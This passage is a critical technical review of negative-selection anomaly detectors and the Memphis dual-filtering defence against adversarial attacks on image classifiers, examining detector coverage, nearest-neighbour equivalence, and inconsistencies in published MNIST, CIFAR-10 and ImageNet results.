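More likely, the detectors did cover nearly all of the volume. Two random points in a 41-dimensional unit cube are typically 2.6 apart, whereas a random point is typically 3.7 from any given corner. Most fields are zero in the sample records that Stibor prints, so the data probably lie near a corner or an edge. A detector that grows from a random point until it approaches such data therefore contains almost every other random point. The attack records are also mostly zeros, so they lie near the normal ones, outside the detector.

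If so, a more accurate coverage estimate would not have helped. Stibor gives the number of random points that keeps the error below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

N = 1 / (4δε²)

The number of dimensions does not appear in this formula, so 25,000 points are enough to measure the covered share of any space to within one percentage point with 90% confidence. V-detector's own rule uses far fewer. At a target of 80% coverage it needs only five covered points, and two of Stibor's runs with identical settings in a square produced 26 and 11 detectors. More points would fix this unsteadiness, but they would still measure volume, and the neighbourhood of the data has almost no volume when there are many dimensions.

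Stibor concluded that negative selection was unsuitable for real anomaly detection and not worth further work. Researchers who remained in the field were milder but largely agreed. Greensmith, Whitbrook and Aickelin (2010), in *Artificial Immune Systems*, count negative selection among a first generation of immune-inspired algorithms that often showed considerable limitations in realistic applications.

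### Using fewer features

One way to address this problem is to describe each item with fewer numbers. Using 10 features instead of 784 pixels reduces the minimum number of detectors around a sample from 3 × 10⁵⁰ to 18. Gupta and Dasgupta's filters likewise work with salient features of the data. But the detectors then miss any change that does not affect the chosen features, however good their coverage.

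An earlier intrusion detector by Hofmeyr and Forrest described a connection by little more than the two computers' addresses and the type of service. Stibor recounts that 2.3 million connections logged over 50 days produced only 3,900 distinct strings, few enough for negative selection to handle. Kim and Bentley objected that such a description cannot reveal some intrusions within a single normal connection, such as unauthorised access from a remote machine. They had used 33 fields to catch more kinds of attack, but generating detectors for that many fields became impractical.

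### Complete coverage amounts to a nearest-neighbour rule

Suppose that spherical detectors could cover everything outside the self radius. Let d(x) be the distance from an input x to the nearest self sample. A detector with centre c has a radius of at most d(c) − r_s. If x lies inside it, then for every self sample s

‖x − s‖ ≥ ‖c − s‖ − ‖x − c‖ > d(c) − (d(c) − r_s) = r_s

So a detector never flags an input within r_s of a sample. If d(x) > r_s, then by assumption some detector covers x. The system therefore flags x exactly when d(x) > r_s.

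This is a nearest-neighbour rule, which compares the distance to the closest normal example with a threshold. It is also Stibor's self-detector scheme, which doesn't need to generate any detectors. V-detector can approximate it but not match it exactly, because its minimum detector size leaves narrow gaps uncovered.

Everything that V-detector flags, the nearest-neighbour rule with the same r_s flags as well. On the same data, any difference between their results is therefore due to incomplete coverage. The difference can be large even with four features. On the blood measurements, with r_s = 0.05 and a quarter of the normal data for training, V-detector detected 58% of the abnormal samples and the nearest-neighbour rule 94%. Their false alarm rates were 3% and 48%. (The two sets of results come from separate studies, so the preparation of the data may have differed a little.)

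Incomplete coverage was arguably a benefit here, since a detector with a 48% false alarm rate is useless. But a larger radius has much the same effect. At r_s = 0.13, the nearest-neighbour rule had a detection rate of 59% and a false alarm rate of 5%, which is close to V-detector's result. Setting the radius directly is simpler than relying on gaps between randomly placed spheres, and it gives the same results every time.

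The nearest-neighbour rule becomes slow with a lot of data because, in its plain form, it compares each input with every normal sample. V-detector compares each input only with the detectors, but other one-class methods can also reduce the number of comparisons. In the network test shown in the table, the SVM used only about 100 of the 9,727 normal records to classify new ones.

### Classifying strings without listing detectors

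In 2006, Stibor reviewed published algorithms for generating string detectors, and all of them took time or memory that grew exponentially with the match length r. A small r, however, put the holes in the wrong place in one experiment, where he wrote 1,000 points from a small region of a square as 16-bit strings, with eight bits for each coordinate. When r was below 8, the holes lay away from the normal points. Between 8 and 11, they lay in and around the normal region, where they correctly let unseen normal points through. Above 11, the detectors began to cover the normal region. It appears that r has to be at least as long as a whole coordinate, and real records have fields much longer than eight bits.

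Stibor also showed that finding r-contiguous detectors can be rewritten as a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. He suspected that generating all the detectors would take at least on the order of 2^r steps, but had not proved it.

But a system can classify strings without generating the detectors one by one. Textor and his co-authors represent the detectors in a compressed structure that they can build and use in polynomial time. For r-contiguous detectors, Textor warns that counting the matches may still be too slow with large files and alphabets. His software therefore offers a score that is faster to compute, the length of the longest run in which a string agrees with any permitted detector.

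Every chunk absent from self is a permitted chunk detector. A program can therefore count the detectors that match a new string without generating any, by storing the chunks that occur at each position in self and counting how many of the new string's chunks are missing from that list. This shortcut is the string counterpart of the nearest-neighbour rule.

So for strings, the number of detectors need not prevent a system from detecting everything its matching rule allows. But the holes remain, and strings are still poorly suited to images.

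### What the negative form adds

If a positive description of self can give the same verdicts, the case for negative detectors has to rest on something other than verdicts or compactness. With r = 20, there are 1,048,576 possible chunks at each position, and 10,000 normal strings can contain at most 10,000 of them. The list of chunks in self is then at most about a hundredth as long as the list of chunks outside it. The negative list is shorter only when self contains more than half of all possible chunks.

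Esponda, Forrest and Helman formally compared positive and negative detection in 2004. Stibor uses their general proof that chunk detectors can recognise everything that r-contiguous detectors can, and sometimes more, as well as their formula for the number of holes. Both results concern which strings a matching rule can separate from self. For chunks, these strings are the same whether a system stores a list of what is normal or of what is not.

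The two forms differ when a system is spread over several machines. Suppose ten machines each hold a tenth of the negative detectors. Each can raise an alarm on its own and will never flag anything in the known self set. A machine with a tenth of the positive list cannot do this, because a chunk missing from its part may be normal and listed on another machine. It would need the whole list or have to query the others.

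A negative system also does not have to keep the normal data once it has its detectors, which could matter if the data are medical records. But the detectors can still reveal information about the data. Anyone who knows a V-detector sphere's radius and r_s can add them to get the distance from its centre to the nearest self sample, and several such distances may be enough to locate the sample. Strings may be safer. A negative database stores a set of strings by describing everything outside it, and Stibor cites work by Esponda and colleagues that connects such databases with the satisfiability problem. This suggests that recovering the original strings can be hard.

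Randomness is the other possible advantage. Each machine can draw its own detectors at random, so an attacker who obtains one set does not know the others. This helps only because each set leaves gaps. If every set covered all of non-self, they would all give the same verdicts, and an attacker with one set could predict the verdicts of the rest.

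## Whether manipulated inputs fall outside the normal region

Negative detectors can catch a manipulated input only if it lies outside self. It might lie outside because the manipulation leaves noise that clean data lack, or because the content does not fit the class the model assigned. For example, if an attacker alters a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labels it "0", the image may contain unusual speckles, and it also looks very little like a 0.

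These reasons call for different checks. The table shows what a good check of each kind would do.

| Input | Label from the model | Noise check | Content check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 3 | 3 | Pass | Pass |
| 3 with heavy noise | 0 | Flag | Flag |
| 3 with an almost invisible change | 0 | Probably pass | Flag |
| Clean 3 that the model misreads | 0 | Pass | Flag |
| 0 with heavy noise | 0 | Flag | Pass |

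An experiment that compares clean 0s with altered digits labelled "0" cannot show which of the two reasons is at work.

### Comparing an input with its predicted class

If the self set contains all ten digits, an altered 3 that the model labels as a 0 still lies close to the clean 3s, so the detectors will probably miss it. Detecting the mismatch requires comparing the image with clean 0s alone, so each class needs its own self set. In *Robust filtering schemes for machine learning systems to defend Adversarial Attacks*, Gupta (2021) uses a small neural network to extract features from 1,000 clean images of a class, then runs V-detector on those features. After the model labels an input, the system checks the input against the detectors for that label.

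A small perturbation does not help the attacker here. If the original 3 is at distance D from the nearest clean 0, adding a perturbation δ leaves it at least D − ‖δ‖ from every clean 0, and this minimum distance is larger when the perturbation is smaller.

However, deciding whether an image is a 0 is a classification task. Dasgupta and Gupta cite work by Ruff and colleagues in which one-class detectors, one for each digit, recognised MNIST digits with over 95% accuracy. In their own experiment, Dasgupta and Gupta used 0 as self and counted both the attacks and the other nine digits as abnormal. Ten sets of detectors, one for each digit, would form a second classifier, and an alarm would mean that it disagreed with the first.

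Using the detectors as a second classifier can be useful because they also catch ordinary mistakes, but the defence is then only as good as that classifier. If the model labels 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly and the detectors reject 10% of those 950, they raise 95 false alarms, although the model made only 50 mistakes. Cats and dogs are harder to tell apart than digits, and Gupta attributes his weaker CIFAR-10 results to the lack of a good feature mapping.

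### Bringing out noise with filters

A noise check needs no label, so it can run before the model. Dasgupta and Gupta apply a filter, such as a blur, to the image and subtract the result from the original to get a difference image. For each of 14 filters, they measure the mean and standard deviation of the difference image's brightness histogram, and the difference image's horizontal and vertical signal-to-noise ratios. This gives 56 numbers in place of 784 pixels, which cuts the number of detectors needed to surround one clean sample to about 27,000.

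Suppose a filter replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours. Five neighbouring pixels in the black background of a clean digit image are all 0, so the difference between the original and filtered values is 0. FGSM with a budget of 0.3 might change the pixels to 0.3, 0, 0.3, 0 and 0.3. The filter then changes the middle three to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2, a difference of 0.2 at each.

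The filter is less useful for photographs. Grass and fur also vary from pixel to pixel, often by more than the 0.03 that the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows, so filtering makes a sizeable difference to clean images too.

Gupta defines the signal-to-noise ratio as

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(S/N)

where S is the mean of the pixel values and N their standard deviation. The name is a little misleading, because the strokes of a digit contribute to N as much as noise does. An image with 20% white pixels and 80% black ones has an SNR of −3.0. If an attack lightens half the black pixels by 0.3 and darkens half the white ones by 0.3, the SNR rises to −0.4. This probably explains why Gupta found a higher SNR in attacked images, where one would expect noise to lower it.

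He uses the difference image because, he argues, subtraction removes the picture and leaves only the effect of the filter, which he writes as K for clean images and Kₐ for adversarial ones. An input with effect k counts as adversarial if |K − k| > |Kₐ − k|, that is, if k is closer to Kₐ than to K. This assumes that a filter affects all clean images about equally, which is more plausible for white digits on black than for photographs. The rule also requires a value for Kₐ, which has to come from examples of attacks.

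### How well the features separate attacks from clean images

Dasgupta and Gupta tested the features on 30,000 clean MNIST images and 10,000 images from each of three attacks, FGSM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner. They applied six standard learning methods to two tasks. The first was to classify each image as clean or as the product of one of the three attacks, and the second was only to separate clean images from manipulated ones. The table shows the accuracy of each method on raw pixels and on the filter features.

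| Method | Four sources, pixels | Four sources, features | Clean or manipulated, pixels | Clean or manipulated, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.845 | 0.999 | 0.970 | 0.999 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.643 | 0.984 | 0.844 | 0.998 |
| Neural network | 0.573 | 0.998 | 0.816 | 0.999 |
| Logistic regression | 0.566 | 0.983 | 0.790 | 0.997 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.562 | 0.983 | 0.737 | 0.999 |
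| Support vector machine | 0.523 | 0.590 | 0.302 | 0.753 |

Half the images were clean, so always answering "clean" would score 0.5 in the first task. Most methods did little better than that on pixels but were almost perfect on the features, so the attacks clearly left traces in these images. The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, improved much less at separating clean from manipulated images, the task that matters for a defence, because its accuracy on pixels was already 0.970.

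The results in the last column also look better than they should. The support vector machine's other scores in that column are consistent with three-quarters of the test images belonging to one group and the machine assigning nearly every image to it. In that case, assigning every image to that group would score 0.75.

Another weakness is that Dasgupta and Gupta generated each attack on a different network: LeNet-5 for FGSM, a five-layer network for JSMA and VGG-16 for Carlini-Wagner. The learning methods may have picked up differences between the networks or in how the images were processed, as well as differences between the attacks.

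The biggest limitation is that all six methods learned from labelled attacks, which negative detectors don't have. So the result shows that the features contain the information needed for detection, but not that detection works when learning only from clean data.

Gupta also ran a test closer to the one-class setting. He set an SNR threshold using 20,000 clean MNIST images and counted how many attacked images exceeded it after each of four image transforms. Depending on the transform, the threshold caught 70% to 99% of FGSM images and 55% to 85% of JSMA images, but at most 30% of Carlini-Wagner images and 15% of DeepFool images.

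He gives no false alarm rate for this test, and his two descriptions of the threshold imply very different ones. If the threshold was the average SNR of the clean images, roughly half of those images would exceed it, and the check would flag clean images more often than Carlini-Wagner ones. If it was the edge of the clean range, false alarms would be rare.

Gupta responds to the missed attacks by arguing that those adding the least noise rarely work outside a computer. When he printed and scanned attacked images, or rotated and blurred them, many stopped fooling the classifier. All the Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool images failed after enough rotation. He argues that an attack strong enough to work after being photographed is noisy enough to detect. This may be true of a road sign, but an attacker who uploads an image file does not need the attack to work through a camera. Gupta lists several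 points where someone could alter the data after it has been digitised.

### The size of the change compared with the self radius

Without noise features, detectors have to rely on distances between images, which an attack barely alters. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If an attacker changes every value by the full budget of 8/255, the image moves a Euclidean distance of

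‖δ‖₂ = (8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

Many attacks make smaller changes. The iterative attack in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks* (2022) changes each value by at most 3/255, which moves the input a distance of no more than 0.65. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026), an image of a horse is still clearly recognisable as a horse after a change of 1.2.

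Now suppose that a new clean photograph differs from the most similar training image by 40/255 in each value. The two are 8.7 apart, so the self radius has to be at least 8.7 for the detectors to let the new photograph through. In so many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, and the distances combine by Pythagoras' theorem. After the attack, the distance to the training image is

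√(8.7² + 1.74²) ≈ 8.87

The attack increases the photograph's distance to its nearest neighbour by 2%, from 8.70 to 8.87. The self radius would need to be between these two values to pass the clean version and flag the altered one. Another photograph would need a different radius, because some clean photographs have much closer neighbours than others. A radius wide enough for most clean photographs will therefore also let most of the attacks through.

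The figure of 40/255 is only an illustration, but Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, measured both distances on synthetic data. They trained a neural network to classify points as lying on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest misclassified point was 0.18 away on average. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest pair was 1.25 apart. A self radius below 1.25 would therefore reject nearly every new clean point, and at a larger radius a step of 0.18 has little effect on whether a point is rejected.

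The distances on MNIST are more favourable to the detector. A budget of 0.3 per pixel lets an attacker move an image up to 0.3 · √784, or 8.4, from the original, so good results on MNIST at that budget are weak evidence that the detector would work on CIFAR-10. Attackers also do not need to move an image that far. For an ordinary MNIST network that Gilmer and colleagues trained, the nearest error was 1.3 away on average.

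### Distance from the data manifold

Distance to the nearest training sample is only one measure of abnormality. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. A new clean image can be far from every training sample and still lie on this surface, while noise may push an image off it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found good evidence that manipulated inputs fall outside the normal region. They used PGD with a budget of 0.3 on a synthetic set of letters whose manifold they knew exactly, and on the handwritten characters in EMNIST. In both cases the attacked images left the manifold almost at a right angle, so their distance from it was about equal to the full length of the perturbation. Jha, Jang and colleagues, in *Detecting Adversarial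 Examples Using Data Manifolds*, estimated the manifold from training samples and found that attacked images lay farther from it than clean ones. The distance grew with the confidence of the attack, so attacks that only just succeed are presumably the hardest to detect.

This is the best support for the premise that manipulated data fall in the non-self region. But it requires a much thinner self region than V-detector uses, because a self radius large enough to reach the next clean image along the surface also extends equally far off the surface.

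Stutz and colleagues also had the original image, which a defender lacks. For EMNIST, they approximated the manifold by a flat space centred on that image and passing through its 50 nearest neighbours. A defender has to estimate where the manifold lies using only the altered image and the training data.

### Errors inside the data distribution

Some adversarial examples stay on the manifold. For each class, Stutz and colleagues trained a generative model that turns a short code into an image of that class. They then changed the code, instead of the pixels, until the classifier mislabelled the image. The changes look like ordinary variation, such as a handwritten 8 losing its tail or a pullover losing its collar. These on-manifold examples were significantly harder to find than the usual kind, and some were slightly off the true manifold because the generative models were imperfect. Stutz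 and colleagues regard them as generalisation errors, the same sort of mistake a classifier makes on unfamiliar clean images.

The spheres allow a cleaner test because the manifold is known exactly. Gilmer and colleagues trained their network on 50 million points and saw no errors on 20 million new ones. They still found errors when they searched with a version of PGD that returned to the sphere after every step. Every point on a sphere is equally likely in the clean data, so a point that an attacker has moved along it is as normal as any other, and a noise check cannot detect it.

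They also proved that such errors are unavoidable unless the classifier is almost perfect. If a model gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and n the number of dimensions. With an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this gives 2.33/22.4, or 0.10, whichever model one uses.

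It is doubtful how far this applies to real images. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set containing 1% of MNIST images, and the average distance from an image to that set was 6.59, so geometry alone does not force errors to lie as close as 1.3. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves that nearby errors are unavoidable for any class that takes up enough of the space, while *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that robust classifiers can exist when each class occupies a small region. Natural images are probably closer to the second case. Even if such errors are avoidable, the on-manifold examples on EMNIST show that current classifiers make them.

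A content check can still catch an error inside the data distribution, because the input does not belong to the predicted class. Whether it does depends on the shape of the classes, as the spheres illustrate. In 500 dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are typically 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere 1.84, and one from each 1.64, so a point on the outer sphere is typically closer to points on the inner sphere than to other points in its own class.

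If the network labels an outer point "inner", detectors for the inner class can flag it because it is 1.64 from the inner samples, which are usually 1.41 from one another. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses this gap to build a nearly perfect classifier that also withstands attacks. But if the network labels an inner point "outer", the point is 1.64 from the outer samples, closer than they are to one another, so any self radius that accepts the outer points will also accept this one.

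### What a better representation would have to do

Supporters of the method can reply that a detector need not measure distances in pixels. A shift of 0.03 per pixel value can change the label, so the change must grow somewhere inside the classifier. In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) classified images by their nearest neighbours in a network's intermediate activations, the values it computes between input and output. Fooling their models took an average change of 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10, more than the 1.74 that a budget of 8/255 allows. They tested classifiers rather than detectors, but their results suggest that distances are more informative in a good representation than in pixels.

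The reply holds only if the representation enlarges manipulations more than it enlarges ordinary differences between clean images. If every distance becomes ten times as large, the self radius must also grow tenfold, and manipulated images are no easier to detect.

The defence also assumes that manipulated inputs still look abnormal in the chosen representation when they fool the classifier. In features taken near the classifier's output, a 3 altered to be classified as "0" has moved far from its original position and towards the 0s, so a detector that compares it with clean 0s will classify it as normal. The features have to come from an earlier layer or a separate network, and even then an attacker who knows them can try to fool both the classifier and the detector.

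It is hard to know whether a representation meets these conditions without attacks to test it on. Gupta chose his class features by how well they separate one class from another, which requires only clean data. But he chose his noise filters after observing what FGSM, JSMA and other attacks do to an image, so the space in which the detectors operate depends partly on known attacks, even if the detectors themselves come from clean data alone.

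## The Memphis filtering system and its test results

Gupta and Dasgupta developed their defence at the University of Memphis in two stages. Their 2021 negative filter runs after a classifier and uses V-detector to check each input against clean examples of the predicted class. The dual-filtering system, published online in January 2022, keeps this check and adds a noise check before the classifier. A related patent application, *System for Dual-Filtering for Learning Systems to Prevent Adversarial Attacks* (2021), describes the input filter as positive verification and the output filter as negative verification.

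### How an input moves through the system

Dasgupta and Gupta describe the following steps:

1. The system picks a sequence of image filters at random from a library, applies them to the input and measures the noise they bring out.
2. If a measurement falls outside the range for clean images, the system rejects the input and stores it in a collection of adversarial examples.
3. Otherwise the system passes the original image, without any filtering, to the classifier, which predicts a class.
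4. The system picks an outlier detector at random, for example V-detector, a one-class SVM or an isolation forest, and checks the input against clean examples of the predicted class.
5. If the detector flags the input, the system rejects it and adds it to the adversarial collection. If not, the system returns the prediction and adds the input to its clean collection.
6. As the two collections grow, the system retrains its outlier detectors and searches for better filter sequences.

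The random choices and the retraining are meant to hinder adaptive attackers. A statistical test on recent inputs guards the retraining. None of the steps requires access to the classifier's internals.

The ranges in step 2 come from clean data alone. For each measurement, Dasgupta and Gupta take the smallest and largest values among the clean images and widen the range by a margin:

lower limit = min − σ/μ, upper limit = max + σ/μ

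Here μ is the mean of the clean values and σ is their standard deviation. The formula is probably a misprint, because σ/μ is negative whenever the mean is, and signal-to-noise ratios in decibels are often negative. If the clean values ran from −5 to −1 with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the limits would be −4.8 and −1.2, and the filter would reject some of the clean images used to set its range. Gupta's pseudocode uses σ as the margin instead of σ/μ, which gives more sensible limits of −5.6 and −0.4.

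The false alarm rate of such a range is easy to estimate. If n clean images set a range without any margin, a new clean image falls outside it with probability 2/(n + 1), which is 0.2% for 1,000 images. Six filters with four measurements each would have 24 ranges, and at most 4.8% of new clean images would fall outside at least one of them. Adding a margin lowers this figure. A change in the incoming data, such as a new camera, could raise it a lot.

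### The search for filter sequences

A single filter is a weak detector. Dasgupta and Gupta tried 31 filters on 250 MNIST images from each of four attacks, and no filter caught more than 75% of the images from any attack. They gave no false alarm rates for this test.

They therefore combine filters into sequences. With 17 filters and at least six in each sequence, there are about 970 trillion possible sequences, so they use a genetic algorithm to find good ones. The algorithm starts with random sequences and repeatedly recombines and alters the best, scoring each sequence on accuracy, speed and the variety of its filters.

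Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of attacks caught):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In an example from Gupta, four filters in turn catch 220, 110, 200 and 220 of 1,000 attacked images, or 750 in all. They also wrongly flag 40 clean images. This gives a precision of 0.95 (750/790), a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.84.

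Calculating this score requires attack images, although Dasgupta and Gupta claim that their strategy does not require generating them. The claim is defensible for a system in operation, which can use inputs it has already flagged. But the search cannot begin until the output filter has caught enough of them, and in the experiments the researchers generated the attacks themselves.

The search also adapts to the images it uses. When Gupta optimised sequences for accuracy alone, their F1 score on CIFAR-10 fell from 90% during the search to 72% on a new random set of images. Rewarding variety as well limited the drop to five points, from 88% to 83%. Variety helps because different types of filter tend to respond to different kinds of noise, so a varied sequence depends less on the attacks used in the search.

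### How the negative detectors performed

When testing the output filter, Gupta regenerated the detectors after every 100 new clean inputs. The table shows results for images that a classifier had labelled "0", tested alongside clean 0s. Gupta describes the scores as average F1 scores, but Dasgupta and Gupta reprint them without saying what they measure.

| Attack | V-detector | One-class SVM | Isolation forest |
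|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| BIM | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| PGD | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| JSMA | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| DeepFool | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The one-class SVM does best on the first three attacks, which spread noise over the whole image. V-detector does best on the other four, and its highest score is on the low-noise Carlini-Wagner attack. This is the most encouraging result for negative detectors in the Memphis experiments.

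V-detector's scores are consistent with a content check, because making the alteration smaller does not help an attacker pass such a check. If V-detector relied mainly on noise, Carlini-Wagner should have been the hardest attack for it to detect.

The SVM's poor result is harder to explain. Its F1 score of 0.42 means it could have caught as few as 27% of the Carlini-Wagner images, if it raised no false alarms. Its boundary may have been too loose, excluding very noisy images but admitting other digits. If so, a tighter boundary might have closed much of the gap. Dasgupta and Gupta do not give the SVM's settings, nor V-detector's self radius, target coverage or number of detectors, so readers cannot tell whether the difference in scores comes from the methods or from the thresholds chosen for them.

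They also measured how V-detector's scores changed as they added clean samples, 100 at a time. Over four steps, the FGSM score rose from 0.86 to 0.93 and the PGD score from 0.92 to 0.95. If the self radius stayed the same, the extra samples enlarged the self region, so the improvement probably came from fewer false alarms rather than more detected attacks.

### Comparisons with other outlier detectors

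Dasgupta and Gupta ran a broader comparison of 22 outlier detectors on all ten MNIST digits and four CIFAR-10 classes. They conclude that V-detector outperforms the others for every attack and data set, but their figures contradict this.

| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, JSMA | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, JSMA | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-detector | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
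| Angle-based | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.996 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.997 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Isolation forest | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| One-class SVM | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Angle-based outlier detection beats V-detector in all six columns. This method measures the angles between lines drawn from the input to pairs of clean points. The angles vary widely when the input is surrounded by clean points, but are small when it is far outside the data, because the clean points then all lie in roughly the same direction.

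V-detector still averages 0.92 over the six columns, second only to the angle-based method's 0.96, and it avoids the sharp drop that some other methods show on Carlini-Wagner. On FGSM images of digits, though, nine other methods score higher.

The k-nearest-neighbours score of 0.07 on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain. With the same features and self radius, a nearest-neighbour rule flags every input that V-detector flags, and using several neighbours only increases the measured distance, so it should not flag fewer. K-nearest neighbours could miss nearly all the attacks that V-detector catches only if the two methods used different features or thresholds.

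More seriously, the results for a given method vary a lot between experiments. The next table shows three sets of scores for MNIST images attacked with FGSM. The first set comes from an experiment that used 1,000 clean 0s for training, and 500 clean and 500 attacked images for testing. The second set comes from the test of seven attacks described above, and the third from the comparison on all ten digits.

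| Method | Digit 0, first experiment | Digit 0, second experiment | All ten digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-detector | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Isolation forest | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| One-class SVM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Angle-based | 0.62 | not tested | 0.999 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The angle-based method rose from 0.62 to 0.999, while the SVM fell from 0.99 to 0.69. Differences in features or settings are a more likely cause than the difficulty of the digits, which can hardly explain both changes. V-detector was fairly stable by comparison, which counts in its favour. But the ranking is not very reliable if a change in set-up can move another method from near the bottom to the top.

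### Results on photographs

Dasgupta and Gupta also tested four classes from CIFAR-10 (cat, truck, dog and ship) and two from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each class had 200 clean and 200 attacked images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, range over four classes | ImageNet, gorilla | ImageNet, hyena |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.92–0.93 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| BIM | 0.71–0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| PGD | 0.90–0.95 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
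| JSMA | 0.70–0.76 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

The scores for the Carlini-Wagner attack, apparently all from CIFAR-10, ranged from 0.62 to 0.76. The CIFAR-10 results are clearly worse than those on digits, and worst for the attacks that do not spread noise over the whole image. Dasgupta and Gupta nevertheless regard the results on both data sets as very good.

There is also reason to doubt that the figures belong to these data sets. The cat class scores 0.93 on FGSM, 0.90 on BIM and 0.95 on PGD, the same as V-detector's scores for the digit 0. Gupta gives a table with the same layout for four MNIST digits and two CIFAR-10 classes. Of the 38 positions where both tables have a score, 27 match to two decimal places, including all six for PGD.

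Different data sets are unlikely to produce such agreement by chance, so some of the scores may be under the wrong headings. If Gupta's headings are correct, many of the scores listed for CIFAR-10 are actually for handwritten digits, and many listed for ImageNet are for CIFAR-10. Until someone repeats the experiment, the ImageNet results are weak evidence that the method works on large photographs.

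### The whole system

The results look best when both filters are used together. Dasgupta and Gupta compare these results with those of seven other detection methods, three of which are shown in the table. Decision mismatch checks whether two models disagree. The image-quality method uses statistical measures of how natural an image looks. Feature squeezing simplifies an image, for instance by reducing its number of colours, and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

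| Method | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | Average over all attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual filtering | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Decision mismatch | 0.93 | not given | 0.93 | not given | 0.93 |
| Image quality | 1.00 | not given | 0.72 | not given | 0.83 |
| Feature squeezing | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.88 | not given | 0.77 |

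The averages cover different attacks. Feature squeezing's average includes its score of 0.20 on Carlini-Wagner, but the two methods above it have no score for that attack. The attack labels are uncertain here too, because the rival methods' scores under HopSkipJump in the full comparison are the same as their scores under DeepFool in another of Gupta's tables.

The negative detectors' contribution to the system's scores matters more for judging whether they work. Gupta tested the input filters alone and reported scores of 1.00 on all four MNIST attacks, so the output filter could not improve those scores. On CIFAR-10, the input filters alone scored between 0.94 and 0.96, and the complete system scored between 0.94 and 0.99.

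On Carlini-Wagner images from CIFAR-10, both versions scored 0.94. If these scores are detection rates, the input filters missed 6% of the images. V-detector alone scored 0.78. If it had caught 78% of the missed images, the total would have risen to nearly 0.99. The score did not rise, which suggests that the two filters tend to miss the same images or that extra false alarms cancelled the benefit.

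The output filter also selects from several outlier detectors, so negative detectors check only some of the inputs. The average of 0.99 is therefore mainly evidence about the input filters, which do not use negative selection.

Gupta also built a web service to screen medical images, using 58,954 small images of six types, including chest CT and breast MRI scans. He reports that the input filters detected 98% of attacks and the output filter 100%. But the output filter's classes were image types, not diagnoses. It could detect an altered head scan labelled as a hand because the image would not look like a hand. If an attacker altered a chest scan to hide a tumour, the image would still look like a chest scan and would probably pass. To catch it, the filter would need separate self sets for healthy and diseased chests, which are much harder to tell apart than chests and hands.

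### What the scores mean when attacks are rare

Half of the images in the photograph tests were attacks. With that split, a detector could get an F1 score of 0.93 by catching 87% of attacks with no false alarms, or by catching every attack but also flagging 15% of clean images. These two detectors might be useful for very different purposes. Dasgupta and Gupta describe the photograph scores as detection rates. If that is what they are, the false alarm rates are missing.

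In use, attacks are likely to be much rarer. If a share p of inputs is manipulated, and a detector has true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the share of its alarms that are real is

p · t / [p · t + (1 − p) · f]

The detector from the earlier example catches 95% of attacks and flags 5% of clean inputs. If only 1 input in 10,000 is manipulated, instead of 10, only about 1 in 530 of its alarms is real. On a balanced test set, 95% of its alarms would be real.

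A service that handles a million inputs a day would receive 100 manipulated ones and catch 95 of them, but it would also flag about 50,000 clean inputs, too many for people to examine. Automatic rejection might be acceptable where a user can take another photograph, but it would be much harder to accept in a hospital or a car.

The false positive rate would have to be below 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real at this attack rate. Tests with a few hundred clean images cannot show that a rate is anywhere near that low. If a detector flags none of 200 clean images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms.

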